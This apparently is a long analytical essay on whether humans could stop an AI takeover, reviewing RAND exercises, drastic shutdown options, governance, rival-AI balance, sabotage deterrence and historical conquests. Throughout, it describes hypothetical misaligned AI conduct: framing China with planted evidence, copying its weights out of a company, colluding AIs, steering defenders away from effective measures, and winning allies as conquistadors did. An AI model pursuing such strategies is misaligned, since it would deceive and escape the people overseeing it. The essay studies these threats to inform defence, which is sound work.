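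Real institutions would also influence each other. Suppose all ten wait for the same intelligence report, which has a 60% chance of arriving in time, and all of them act if it does. The defence then has a 60% chance of success, however many of them it needs. If each institution instead had an independent 60% chance of acting, the defence would succeed 38% of the time when it needed seven institutions and 99.99% of the time when it needed only one. Relying on the same report therefore improves the odds when seven are needed but makes them much worse when one is enough, because a late report stops all ten.

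### An attack with no known author

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise about an AI attack that RAND ran four times in 2025, with about 50 participants in all. Some were current or former US officials and the rest were mostly policy analysts. They played the president's senior national security advisers during a huge cyberattack that had struck vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. At first nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the story, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread around the world and were taking over factories.

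The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they would consider it an act of war and want to deter or pre-empt further Chinese moves, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, the players might want China in an international coalition. If the culprit was a rogue AI, they thought they would quickly need China's close cooperation to secure networks and stop the agents from spreading, which would be hard to get while mobilising against China.

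An AI might be able to exploit this by leaving false evidence that pointed to Beijing, which could push Washington towards the response that made a joint defence least likely. It would only have to deceive one government, because a military build-up by that government would give the other a real reason for alarm.

The players found some measures that made sense whoever was to blame. They could strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure, isolate data centres that might be compromised and prepare to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But they didn't know which systems were most vulnerable, and they thought the government was poorly equipped to shut them down. It would need help from the companies that made and ran the machines, some of them abroad. Private companies also had much of the expertise needed to analyse the AI. Some players suggested building physical off-switches into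 machines, although two groups raised concerns about security and civil rights.

These exercises can't show how likely such an attack is or how long real investigators would take to explain it, because RAND wrote both into the scenario. Every participant also played an American official, so nobody had to persuade a suspicious Chinese government or a company reluctant to close its own network. A real response could be slower than the one they discussed, or faster if governments had prepared.

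### Stopping an AI that has spread

Many of the players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) reached a similar conclusion about three drastic measures that the United States might try alone at short notice.

One option is to set off nuclear weapons high above the Earth. The electromagnetic pulse could damage electronics and power grids over a wide area, but its effect on any particular data centre is very uncertain because buildings block much of the pulse. Vermeer estimates that covering even a tenth of the world's land with a strong pulse might take about 150 detonations. People would also lose power and communications they needed for their defence, while an AI with shielded machines or backups might recover.

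Other nuclear powers could also mistake the detonations for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate. The United States could carry out this plan alone, but could do so safely only if those powers understood and believed its stated purpose.

Shutting down the internet would be less violent but would still disrupt banking, emergency services and industry. Vermeer considers interfering with the systems that direct traffic, attacking the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, and physically disconnecting major cables and exchanges. The internet has no single off-switch. Networks meet at more than 1,000 exchanges, and most of the largest network operators are probably outside the United States.

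The internet's address directory might be easier to disable, because nine of the twelve organisations that run its central servers have their headquarters in the United States. But a capable AI could bypass the directory by using numerical addresses directly. An internet shutdown would at best contain the AI, and people would then have to find and remove it without using the internet to organise the work.

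The last option is to release specialised AI programs that would either use up the computing power the rogue AI needed or find the rogue AI and delete it. Vermeer thinks these programs are more likely to work than the other measures, but they are highly speculative, and humans might lose control of them too.

Vermeer assumes the AI is spread around the world, or soon will be, and can survive without people to maintain it. He also leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and anything that would require long negotiations during the crisis. So his paper is a poor guide to how humans would do against a weaker AI in a known location. He thinks governments that had planned together beforehand would have better options, because each could act quickly on its own territory.

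### Surviving without winning

Vermeer is more confident that some people would survive an AI's attempt to kill everyone. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he describes a RAND study that started from the hypothesis that humans are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed for any AI to wipe out. His team looked at nuclear war, disease and climate change.

They concluded that even detonating all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. But they couldn't rule out extinction from a combination of engineered diseases, or from gases that warm the planet far more strongly than carbon dioxide. Either attack would be immensely difficult to carry out.

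Being dispersed helps humanity survive because only one viable community has to hold out, as in the first row of the table above. Stopping a takeover might require many communities to act together, which is harder if they are scattered and cannot communicate.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI already in control would not need to hurry. The AI could spend centuries finding the remaining communities, or use some people against others. This is a good objection to treating survival as safety. People who survived only because the AI had not yet reached them would have lost control of their future, whether or not it ever killed everyone.

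Vermeer's team also listed four things an AI would need to do to cause human extinction. It would have to adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of the necessary physical systems, get people to help while hiding what it was doing, and be able to keep operating after society collapsed. Because it would need all four, humans could stop it by preventing any one of them.

A takeover would require less than human extinction would, because the AI wouldn't need to want anyone dead and could keep people working in its power stations instead of replacing them. Defenders would still have two of the four chances to stop it: keeping it away from important physical systems, or discovering its plans early enough.

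### How governments have responded to other dangers

Even early discovery might not be enough. People who expect a weak response to AI point to dangers that governments saw but handled badly. Federal rules kept most American laboratories from using their own COVID-19 tests until the end of February 2020, more than a month after doctors found the country's first case. American law still allowed experiments that make viruses more dangerous even after the pandemic. The United States and Russia keep nuclear missiles ready to launch on warning of an attack, although a false alarm could start a war. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until someone pays, has been a problem for many years, partly because nobody can effectively ban the freely available software that criminals use.

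These failures have different causes. The delay in testing came from rules that one government could change, and did. Neither nuclear power wants to reduce its readiness unless the other does too. Ransomware is the most discouraging comparison for AI, because defenders have to protect a vast number of computers and attackers can choose the weakest.

In January and February 2025, 24 experts judged 11 kinds of legal and policy measures over three rounds of a survey for RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*. They had limited confidence that most of the measures were feasible or desirable, and their doubts grew as the survey went on. RAND concluded that comprehensive US federal action against catastrophic AI risks was unlikely in the near term. The survey took place more than a year before the attack on Hugging Face, so it doesn't show how experts or politicians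 would react to a major incident.

Governments have sometimes done much better. In 1974 chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer that protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica. Two years later, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to limit CFCs and similar chemicals. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and countries have phased out about 99% of the substances it covers.

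The Montreal Protocol dealt with several problems that a defence against AI would also face. It restricted trade with countries that stayed outside, which gave them a reason to join. Richer countries later agreed to help poorer ones pay to phase out CFCs. A fairly small number of companies made CFCs, so production was easier to control, and industry could develop substitutes. AI developers would find it harder to accept a halt, because there is no obvious substitute for the most capable models.

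The process also took 13 years from the first warning to the treaty. Cooperation can be faster in an emergency. In March 2003 the World Health Organization issued a global alert about severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a new and often fatal disease. Laboratories in several countries shared their results and identified the virus within about a month. By July health workers had contained the outbreak, although China had at first concealed its extent.

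Isolation worked well against SARS partly because patients were most infectious when they were visibly ill. COVID-19 was much harder to contain because people could spread it before they had symptoms. An AI that copied itself widely before doing anything suspicious would be hard to contain for the same reason.

### Chips, power and time

Humans initially control the data centres, power stations and chip factories that an AI needs. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. If either stopped work, the supply of new chips would shrink sharply, so one institution could do a great deal for this part of the defence by itself. But the chips already in data centres would keep running, so cutting off the supply would slow an AI's growth without stopping an attack already under way.

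Switching off existing hardware works best before the AI has spread. If each data centre's operators independently have a 90% chance of acting in time, an AI in a single data centre would be stopped 90% of the time. If it has copied itself to ten data centres and could recover from any one of them, all ten have to switch it off, and the chance of stopping it falls to 35%. With copies in 100 data centres, the chance would be only about 37% even if each centre's operators were 99% likely to act in time.

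The best time to act may also be when the evidence is weakest. If a company sees one of its models copying files to an unexpected server, the cause might be an attempted escape, a software fault or an employee's experiment. Shutting down every time would be expensive, and after several false alarms staff might hesitate at the next alarm. Clear rules about who can order a shutdown, and on what evidence, would save time. So would regular practice, which Somani and colleagues recommend for developers.

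*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) calls for governments to build the ability to halt dangerous AI activities and to prepare international agreements before a crisis. Other proposals borrow from controls on the materials for nuclear and chemical weapons. Governments would track advanced chips, perhaps with devices that report each chip's location, and try to stop smuggling. Companies would guard the weights of their most capable models against theft.

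Tracking chips would let defenders know which data centres they had to reach, but it wouldn't make any government more willing to switch the chips off. Tracking would be less useful against an AI that could run on ordinary computers, since there are far too many of those to track.

A government could use a system that can halt AI anywhere to cripple its rivals or silence its opponents, and Barnett and Scher include permanent authoritarian rule among the catastrophes they want to prevent. Requiring several countries to approve a shutdown would make such abuse harder, but it would also slow the response and let one country block it. Similar problems arise in the rows of the table where many institutions have to act.

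An agreement between the major powers might also leave gaps in other countries. Goldstein notes that states with weak political institutions are especially vulnerable to civil war, and that AI systems could form their own state by winning one. Other countries could refuse to sell that state chips, but they could switch off the computers already there only with its consent or by attacking it.

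## Whether rival AI systems would keep the balance

Humans would have their best chance of matching an attacking AI if other companies and governments had AI systems strong enough to stop it and those systems stayed on the human side.

### How power is usually divided

People who doubt that any AI could take over the world often argue from how power is distributed now. Wealth among individuals, revenue among companies and power among countries all roughly follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few hold a great deal and most hold little. But a single holder rarely has more than 80% of the total, so the sceptics infer that one AI, or one united group of AIs, probably wouldn't either.

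Suppose there are ten AI companies, and the second-largest is half the size of the largest, the third is a third of its size, and so on. The largest then has 34% of the total. It would have more than 80% if the second were an eighth of its size, the third a twenty-seventh, and so on.

The conclusion depends on what we compare AI with. Power among biological species is extremely unequal, with one species dominating all the others. If advanced AI is more like a new species than a new company, the usual distribution of revenue is a poor guide.

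Counting owners can also be misleading. If ten countries with equal armies all use copies of the same model to run them, power is evenly divided between the countries but not between different AIs. And an AI might not need 80% of the world's power to take over if its rivals wouldn't unite against it.

### When both sides have advanced tools

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to an ending of the AI 2027 scenario in which the leading AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. He says the scenario makes this AI enormously powerful but leaves everyone else's defences much as they are today. He thinks this contradicts the scenario's forecast that cancer and ageing will be curable by 2029.

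He expects the defenders to have advanced tools as well. Cleaner indoor air might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, rapid testing by a further factor of 3, and even a crude boost to the immune system by another factor of 1.5. Together these would cut transmission by a factor of 18.

Each person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others if nobody is immune, so an eighteenfold cut in transmission would be just enough to stop it spreading. But Buterin's range for the cut is roughly tenfold to twentyfold, and after a tenfold cut each patient would still infect more than one other person. The cut would also be smaller if only half of all transmission happened in places with cleaner air. The air measures would then reduce total transmission by a factor of 1.6 instead of 4, and all three measures together would reduce it by a factor of only about 7.

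Buterin argues that a good chance of its attack even partly failing could deter an already powerful AI, though he doesn't expect humans to win such a war cleanly. Suppose an AI has 60% of the world's resources in peacetime and would have everything after a successful attack. If it would lose everything in a failed attack, it should attack only if its chance of success is above 60%. If failure would still leave it with 40%, the threshold falls to about 33%. Deterrence therefore depends on both how many people would survive and what they could do to the AI afterwards.

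He names three preconditions for the defence. Local authorities that the AI doesn't control must run physical security, the AI must be unable to hack all of their defences at once, and it must not have persuaded people that they have nothing to defend against. He is optimistic about preventing hacking in the long run, because developers could use AI to find the flaws in their software before releasing it. But he accepts that an attacker who had such a tool first would find many flaws. He suggests countering persuasion by giving people, starting with politicians and officials, a loyal AI that checks what they are told.

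Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, doubts in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025) that such loyal AIs would exist. In the scenario, nobody learns in time how to make AIs loyal, and Kokotajlo imagines the leading companies absorbing or crushing their competitors. People would then be asking for defences from the same AIs that were planning the attack. Those AIs could work on many impressive defences and neglect the few that would stop them.

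Tom Davidson, a researcher in the same discussion, thought people might catch this. A company could ask human experts to list the most promising defences, then check whether the AI had left out any good ideas. Kokotajlo replied that experts would disagree about the list, so an omission wouldn't prove much. That seems right for a company that already trusts its AI. A suspicious company could learn more from Davidson's test, especially if it repeated it in fields where experts already knew the answers.

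Kokotajlo also pointed out that surviving an attack is different from winning a war. France might protect its power grid from hackers and still lose to an army of robots built with the combined industry of the United States and China. He conceded that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in AI 2027.

### Copying the attacker's strategy

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, makes a more general argument that humans could keep up. It rests on what he calls the *strategy-stealing assumption*, named after a proof in game theory. In some games, such as noughts and crosses, an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a strategy that always won, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy too. Both players would be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have such a strategy.

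In the AI version, humans with capable, aligned AI can copy whatever a misaligned AI does to gain influence, such as buying chips or building factories. Humans who start with 90% of the world's resources should therefore be able to keep about 90%. They don't have to understand every step, as long as their AI gathers resources that will be useful for many purposes and leaves people in control of them.

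Critics reply that people may not want to do what a misaligned AI would do. An AI that cares only about the distant future can reinvest everything it earns, while people also want to spend money on themselves. Suppose humans have 90% of all capital and a misaligned AI has 10%. If both earn 10% a year and humans spend half of their earnings, the AI catches up after about 47 years. If AI made the economy grow so fast that both earned 100% a year, the misaligned AI would catch up in less than eight years.

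People may also give their resources to a misaligned AI because they think it is safe. An aligned AI that defers to its users has to work around their mistakes, which puts it at a disadvantage against an AI that doesn't defer to anyone. If the best strategy is too complicated for people to understand, they will have to approve it based on the AI's explanation.

The game-theory proof also assumes that both players have the same moves. Humans can copy an AI's investments, but they can't usefully copy its release of a virus that kills people and doesn't harm computers. The assumption is therefore more convincing for economic competition than for war.

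On any of these arguments, rival AIs can protect people from an attack only if they are close enough to the attacker in ability, they oppose it instead of joining it, and someone lets them act in time. Attacking also can't be so much easier than defending that a slightly weaker defender is bound to lose.

### What a four-month lead means

Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, were about four months behind the best models overall. This is encouraging for people who want many rival AI systems, since anyone with enough chips can run an open model.

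One way to picture a four-month lag is by the length of tasks an AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. In July 2025 Buterin put the doubling time for this length at roughly seven months. Later estimates are about four months, and in January 2026 METR calculated 89 days for models since 2024.

| Doubling time | Advantage in task length after four months | After six months |
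|---|---|---|
| Seven months | 1.5 times | 1.8 times |
| Four months | 2 times | 2.8 times |
| 89 days | about 2.5 times | about 4 times |

If the open model could do an eight-hour task, then at the two faster rates a model four months ahead could do a task of 16 to 20 hours.

A model that can do tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as strong in a fight, because much depends on how many copies each side can run and who controls the factories and weapons. Two companies with equally good models would be unevenly matched if one had ten times as many chips. A small difference in ability could also matter a great deal if it let one side design a weapon or break into a network that the other couldn't.

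The lag between rival AI systems may be larger than the lag between their public models, because companies use some models internally before releasing them and never release others. The main model in the attack on Hugging Face was one of these internal systems. Defenders who compared themselves only with released models would not have known how far behind they were.

Kokotajlo thinks a defender six months behind would probably lose during very fast progress, because the stronger AI could find a plan that the weaker one had missed. He would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of each other, but he expects safety work to delay a careful company by more than that. Davidson thought a six-month lag might be acceptable, since an AI would need years to build the physical infrastructure for a takeover. If that took two years, a defender six months behind could still match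 the attacker's present abilities 18 months before the infrastructure was finished. This delay would be little help against an attack that needed only software and took a week.

### How a small lead could grow

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argues that a modest lead in AI might be decisive even without a sudden jump in progress. He assumes that the arrival of advanced AI will resemble the Industrial Revolution but go 10 to 100 times faster. He thinks a country 30 years ahead of everyone else during the industrial era could have conquered the world, since iron-hulled steamships, for example, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. At the faster pace he assumes, a lead of between about four months and three years could be enough.

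A company could get such a lead without producing more ideas than the rest of the world combined, because it could use everyone's published ideas while keeping its own secret. Kokotajlo expected secrets to last long enough for this. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, but still took four more years to build its own. Kokotajlo put the chance that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage in this kind of world at 30% or more.

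He later withdrew a central step of the argument, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If one company has 30 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival finds ten a year, the company is three years ahead. If faster progress lets the rival find 100 a year, the same 30 ideas give the company a lead of less than four months.

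Faster progress therefore shortens the lead a company has as well as the lead it needs. In this example, a tenfold speed-up cuts the lead needed for conquest from 30 years to three, but it also cuts the company's lead from three years to 0.3. The company still has only a tenth of the lead it needs. To do better, it has to add to its secret ideas much faster than before. Kokotajlo thought this might happen if a single company did about 30% of the strategically important research. He also pointed out that such a company wouldn't need to defeat a government in a war if it could gain control of it through lobbying and other means.

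In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Buterin said the balance depends on how AI abilities grow. If all AIs grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between the leader's abilities and the follower's stays the same. If growth speeds up, the ratio can rise. For example, if the follower stays four months behind, the leader is twice as capable when abilities double every four months, but 16 times as capable when they double every month. A sudden discovery that only one company had would be worse for the balance, because that company could use it to make the next discoveries first.

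Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar conclusion about countries. They think gradual improvements would let rival states keep rough military parity. A decisive advantage would require an extremely fast leap that also undermined the other side's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. These demanding conditions apply to a country trying to defeat others, but a misaligned AI that several countries were already running might not have to defeat any of them from outside.

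### Which side the rivals would take

Equally strong rival AI systems protect people only if they don't join the attacker. In his Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky says a balance of power is a reasonable answer to many fears about new military technology. But if AIs as a group have different goals from humans and are willing to cooperate against them, he doesn't think a balance between the AIs' owners would help. The outcome would then depend on the total strength of AIs compared with that of humans.

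Having more companies raises the chance that at least one has an aligned AI. If each of four companies had an independent 30% chance, the chance of at least one success would be 76%. But companies use similar methods and data, so they may succeed or fail together. If they always did, the chance would still be 30% however many companies there were. Variety in how companies train their AIs could therefore protect people more than having more companies would.

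Some misaligned AIs might side with humans. Suppose three of them could take over the world together and split it equally. Humans could offer one of them 80% of all future resources, instead of a third, to help defeat the other two. An AI that valued each additional resource less than the last might accept far less than 80%. Davidson added that humans could write their offers into law, whereas AIs plotting a takeover would have to rely on promises from partners who were lying to everyone else.

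Lukas Finnveden, replying to him in the discussion, agreed that people should try to make such deals but doubted people would offer enough. He also expected people to have trouble judging which AI was telling the truth once all of them were much smarter than humans. The AIs might not need to trust each other's promises if they could arrange to keep some bargaining power after the takeover.

The risk that one AI will defect still makes a conspiracy harder. If each of the three AIs had a 20% chance of reporting the plot, independently of the others, humans would hear about it almost half the time. They would then need evidence they could check themselves, such as a record of an AI trying to copy its weights out of the company.

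### Time to act and the cost of defence

A loyal and capable AI would be no use as a defender if its owner didn't let it act. A company would hesitate to let its AI break into a competitor's data centre, and a government would hesitate to give an AI control of its weapons. If an attack took an hour and officials needed a day to approve a response, the defending AI would act too late. Approval in advance would remove the delay, but it would also give the AI the kind of power people were afraid of it having.

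Buterin prefers defences that work without such permission. Clean air and secure software protect people no matter who attacks, and they can't easily be turned into weapons. He compares this to giving sheep armour instead of hunting wolves. Kokotajlo also prefers such defences where they are possible but thinks they often aren't. For example, we deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, because we can't make everyone impossible to kill.

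The defenders' share of resources matters less if attacking takes few resources. Defenders with 90% of all resources have nine times as much as an attacker with the other 10%. That single attacker could still overwhelm them if it found a method of attack that takes more than nine times as many resources to stop as to carry out.

This ratio probably differs between kinds of attack and may change over time. Buterin expects software to become very secure once AI can check every line of it, but tiny armed drones might remain hard to stop. Kokotajlo thinks attackers will generally have the advantage where AI is involved, which is one reason he wants countries to control AI development together.

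### Deterrence by sabotage

States might also try to stop anyone from building an AI that could upset the balance. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states deter each other by threatening to sabotage any rival project that seems likely to lead to dominance. The paper calls this *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

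Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the United States and China would watch each other's AI projects closely. If one saw the other making a bid for superintelligence, it could begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and finally bomb the data centres. Each side would expect this and hold back. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation after an attack, MAIM threatens to disable a project before it is finished.

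The plan relies on each state knowing what the other is doing. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, criticises the plan mainly for this reliance. Satellites and spies can find chips and data centres, but a better algorithm is much harder to detect. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that needed much less computing power than they expected. Progress could also happen too quickly for a rival to notice and respond, or happen in many laboratories at once.

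False alarms may be as dangerous as missed breakthroughs. Suppose ten of 1,000 large AI projects are dangerous, and intelligence agencies correctly identify nine of them. If the agencies also wrongly flag 5% of the harmless projects, they will raise about 50 false alarms, and only about 15% of the projects they flag will be dangerous. A state that attacked after every alarm would mostly hit harmless projects, but if it waited for better evidence, it might act too late.

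Spying could add to the danger, since an agent sent to monitor a project could also steal its methods. If each side feared that the other was about to strike, it might strike first, as in Goldstein's account of power shifts. Katzke and Futerman think a state might risk a limited attack on American data centres or chip factories if the alternative was to lose its nuclear deterrent for good.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that better security could make AI projects hard to hack or sabotage secretly. The only remaining threat would then be a missile attack, a dangerously unstable basis for peace. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* explains that proposals relying on sabotage also assume states can detect some level of progress and interrupt it early enough to prevent AI from becoming smarter than humans.

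Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend the proposal by arguing that powerful states would try to stop a rival from gaining a permanent advantage. They expect threats of sabotage with or without a formal strategy, and they think the right measures could make those threats more stable. Some of their proposals are fairly modest, such as better communication between governments and building large data centres away from cities.

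Even if MAIM worked perfectly between states, it wouldn't directly deter a misaligned AI. It might keep such an AI from being built, or at least give people more time to make AI safe. But if one had already spread secretly through the computers of two rival states, each government would be watching the other instead of the AI.

### If AIs fought each other

*Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Ben Zweibelson, Marine Corps University Press, 2026) opens with a fictional war between two well-matched AIs. In 2030 an American AI persuades the government to give it control of all US defences by claiming that nothing else can stop China's AI. The Chinese AI responds to the threat within 12 hours. The two AIs destroy each other and almost all advanced technology, even though the American side had rules against any AI harming a human. People are left with roughly the technology of the 17th century.

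Zweibelson invented the story to illustrate a danger, so it isn't evidence that such a war is likely. But it shows why a rule against killing people directly might not protect them. The 17th-century world supported fewer than a tenth as many people as are alive now, so billions could starve after a war in which neither AI had aimed a weapon at a human.

People would have better prospects if one of the AIs were aligned and won quickly, because it could repair the damage and would have reason to. In a long war, an aligned AI might have to choose between protecting people and winning, a choice its opponent would not face. The opponent could also take hostages, since it would know what the aligned AI cared about.

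A war between two misaligned AIs might have to weaken both severely before humans could take advantage of it. If both AIs began ten times as strong as humanity, each would have to lose nine-tenths of its strength before humans could match it, even if humans lost nothing. The AIs could foresee that a war might weaken them this much, which would give them another reason to settle.

Humans might do better by making themselves useful before the fighting started. Two evenly matched AIs could each want help from the people who ran power stations and chip factories, and might offer them good terms. But an AI that couldn't win those people over would want to stop them from helping its rival, which could put them in danger.

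## What conquests, small wars and coups show

In the early 16th century, small groups of Europeans took over huge territories in the Americas and seized ports around the Indian Ocean, often by joining one side in a local war. In a 2020 essay, Kokotajlo uses three of these conquests to challenge the idea that an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over.

### Three conquests

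Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec Empire had several million people, more than 200,000 of them in its capital, Tenochtitlan. Cortés entered the city as a guest, took the emperor hostage and ruled through him. When the Spanish governor sent a force twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him, Cortés defeated it and recruited the survivors. An uprising drove him out of the capital in 1520, but he returned with a far larger army and captured it in 1521.

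Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, just after an epidemic and a civil war. He promised the emperor a peaceful meeting, ambushed him there and took him hostage. The Spaniards later killed the emperor and ruled through puppet emperors. One of them, Manco Inca, rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he couldn't retake the capital. Spain didn't complete its conquest until 1572.

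Afonso de Albuquerque, who fought for Portugal, usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and in several battles his enemies had more cannons than he did. He wanted to control the trade of the Indian Ocean by holding its most important ports. He failed to capture Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea, in 1513, and he didn't secure Hormuz, at the entrance to the Persian Gulf, until 1515, so Kokotajlo is too generous in saying that Afonso had completed this plan by 1513. Even so, Portugal, a small country, had become a major power in an ocean on the other side of Africa.

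Kokotajlo concludes that a small force with modest advantages can sometimes conquer large areas quickly, even if it knows little about them beforehand and its leaders are fighting each other. He calls this suggestive but says it doesn't prove anything about AI.

Kokotajlo denies that he picked only the successes, on the grounds that all three conquerors came from the same corner of Europe within a few decades. But in a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he guessed that six to twelve expeditions had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force sent to arrest Cortés, later landed in Florida with about 300 men, of whom only four survived. Florida had no emperor to kidnap and no central government to take over, so a highly centralised society may be easier for a small group to capture.

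### Weapons, disease, experience and allies

Steel, horses and guns were new to the Aztecs and Incas, but they didn't make the Spaniards invincible. The guns took about two minutes to reload. Many Spaniards exchanged their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors could have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment and trained them to use it. Some critics think he underrates horses, because European infantry took centuries to learn how to stop a cavalry charge and the Incas had only a few years.

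Other critics think disease mattered most. Smallpox and other European diseases killed a very large share of the people of the Americas, which helped the invaders keep what they had taken. But smallpox reached Tenochtitlan only after Cortés had fled, and it killed his allies as well as his enemies. Disease played no part in Afonso's success, so a small force can win without an epidemic. However, Pizarro and, to some extent, Cortés attacked societies that were already in chaos.

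Kokotajlo, who says he is not a historian, guesses that the invaders were better at strategy and diplomacy because they had more practice. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, and Pizarro could learn from Cortés. No AI has practised taking over the world, but Kokotajlo suggests that greater intelligence might make up for this. We can't learn from the conquests whether it would. An AI would at least have read about Cortés, and its human opponents would have no earlier fight with an AI to learn from.

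Local allies may be the most important factor. At the final siege of Tenochtitlan, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 allied warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. About one in a hundred of his soldiers was Spanish, and the two armies may have been roughly equal in size.

In the discussion after Kokotajlo's talk, a critic cited *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, by the historian Matthew Restall, to dispute the idea that the native peoples were a single group. They were often hostile to each other and looked for allies against the strongest local power. The city of Tlaxcala, Cortés's main ally, was using him to destroy an enemy, and he was using Tlaxcala in turn. Spanish accounts are a poor guide to this relationship because, as Gardiner explains in *The Aztec Empire*, they portray the conquest as a just war and the native population as childlike.

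The conquest of Mexico therefore suggests that a small group can join a fairly even war and end up ruling both sides, but it is weak evidence that 500 people can defeat an empire by themselves. The Tlaxcalans knew they were at war with the Aztecs and had a real chance of losing. They won but became subjects of Spain, though with some privileges.

Kokotajlo imagines something similar with AI. People with AI advisers defeat people without them, and by the end of the war the advisers are in charge. The human armies could be evenly matched throughout, and neither would know it was helping an AI take over.

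In his talk, Kokotajlo describes conquest as persuading people to obey, with each victory bringing new allies for the next battle. A force of 500 that doubled after every victory would have more than 100,000 soldiers after eight victories. If the invaders' advantage is large enough to sustain this growth, the size of their empire may depend mostly on how much there is to conquer.

But this growth has always stopped before an empire covered the world. One participant in the discussion estimated that the largest premodern empires usually reached about 60 million people, and that the few that grew much larger soon split. Two likely reasons are slow communication and quarrels over who should succeed a dead ruler. Neither would limit an AI much, since it could send orders around the world in less than a second and wouldn't have to die.

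### Small wars that the weaker side won

France controlled Indochina for more than sixty years with a local army of only 15,000. By 1954 it had almost 200,000 soldiers there and lost. The United States later sent 500,000 to Vietnam and also had to withdraw. In both wars the stronger side could have sent many more troops. *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (Mack, 1975) tries to explain why it gave up instead.

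His answer is that the two sides had different things at stake. The insurgents were fighting an occupier in their own country, so for them the war was total. They could not invade France or the United States, so for those countries it was limited, and as the costs rose, people there began to ask whether the war was worth it. In Algeria, the insurgents didn't need to defeat the French army as long as they could outlast French support for the war. French forces crushed the rebels in Algiers in 1957, but their use of torture helped turn French opinion against the war, and France left within five years.

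The political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft wanted to know how often this happens. He measures a country's material power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces, and calls a war asymmetric if one side has at least ten times as much as the other. He then halves the stronger side's figure, because great powers have commitments elsewhere, so the adjusted ratio has to be at least five to one. In 1965 the United States had 194 million people and 2.5 million troops, while North Vietnam had 19 million people and 256,000 troops. The adjusted ratio was about

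(194 × 2.5 ÷ 2) ÷ (19 × 0.256) ≈ 50.

Multiplying population by number of soldiers makes the gap between two countries look larger. A country with slightly more than three times its opponent's population, and the same advantage in soldiers, counts as ten times as powerful.

Arreguín-Toft's 2005 book, *How the Weak Win Wars*, gives these results:

| Period | Asymmetric wars | Won by the weaker side |
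|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 11.8% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 20.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 34.9% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 51.2% |

The last figure is 22 wars out of 43, so one fewer victory would have put it below half. In an earlier article with the same title, Arreguín-Toft (2001) also counted stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the stronger side. The weaker side did worse in a database of 63 insurgencies since the Second World War, cited in Stoker's *Six Reasons Insurgencies Lose*, in which the insurgents won only 41% of the time.

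Arreguín-Toft thinks Mack's explanation is incomplete because it doesn't account for why weak sides began to win more often. He argues that the result depends on whether the two sides use the same kind of strategy. A direct strategy tries to destroy the enemy's armed forces, while an indirect one, such as guerrilla warfare or terrorising civilians, tries to destroy the enemy's will to fight. The stronger side won 76% of the time when both sides used the same kind, but the weaker side won 63% of the time when they used different kinds. Wars in which the strategies differed also lasted longer, which gave the stronger side's public more time to lose patience.

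The weaker side won far more often when the two sides used different strategies, but such wars were rare. Arreguín-Toft's percentages imply about 22 of them among the 170 wars he could classify. The weaker side won about 14 of those 22 and about 36 of the other 148, so most of its victories came in wars where his theory would have predicted defeat.

### Whether the stronger side could go home

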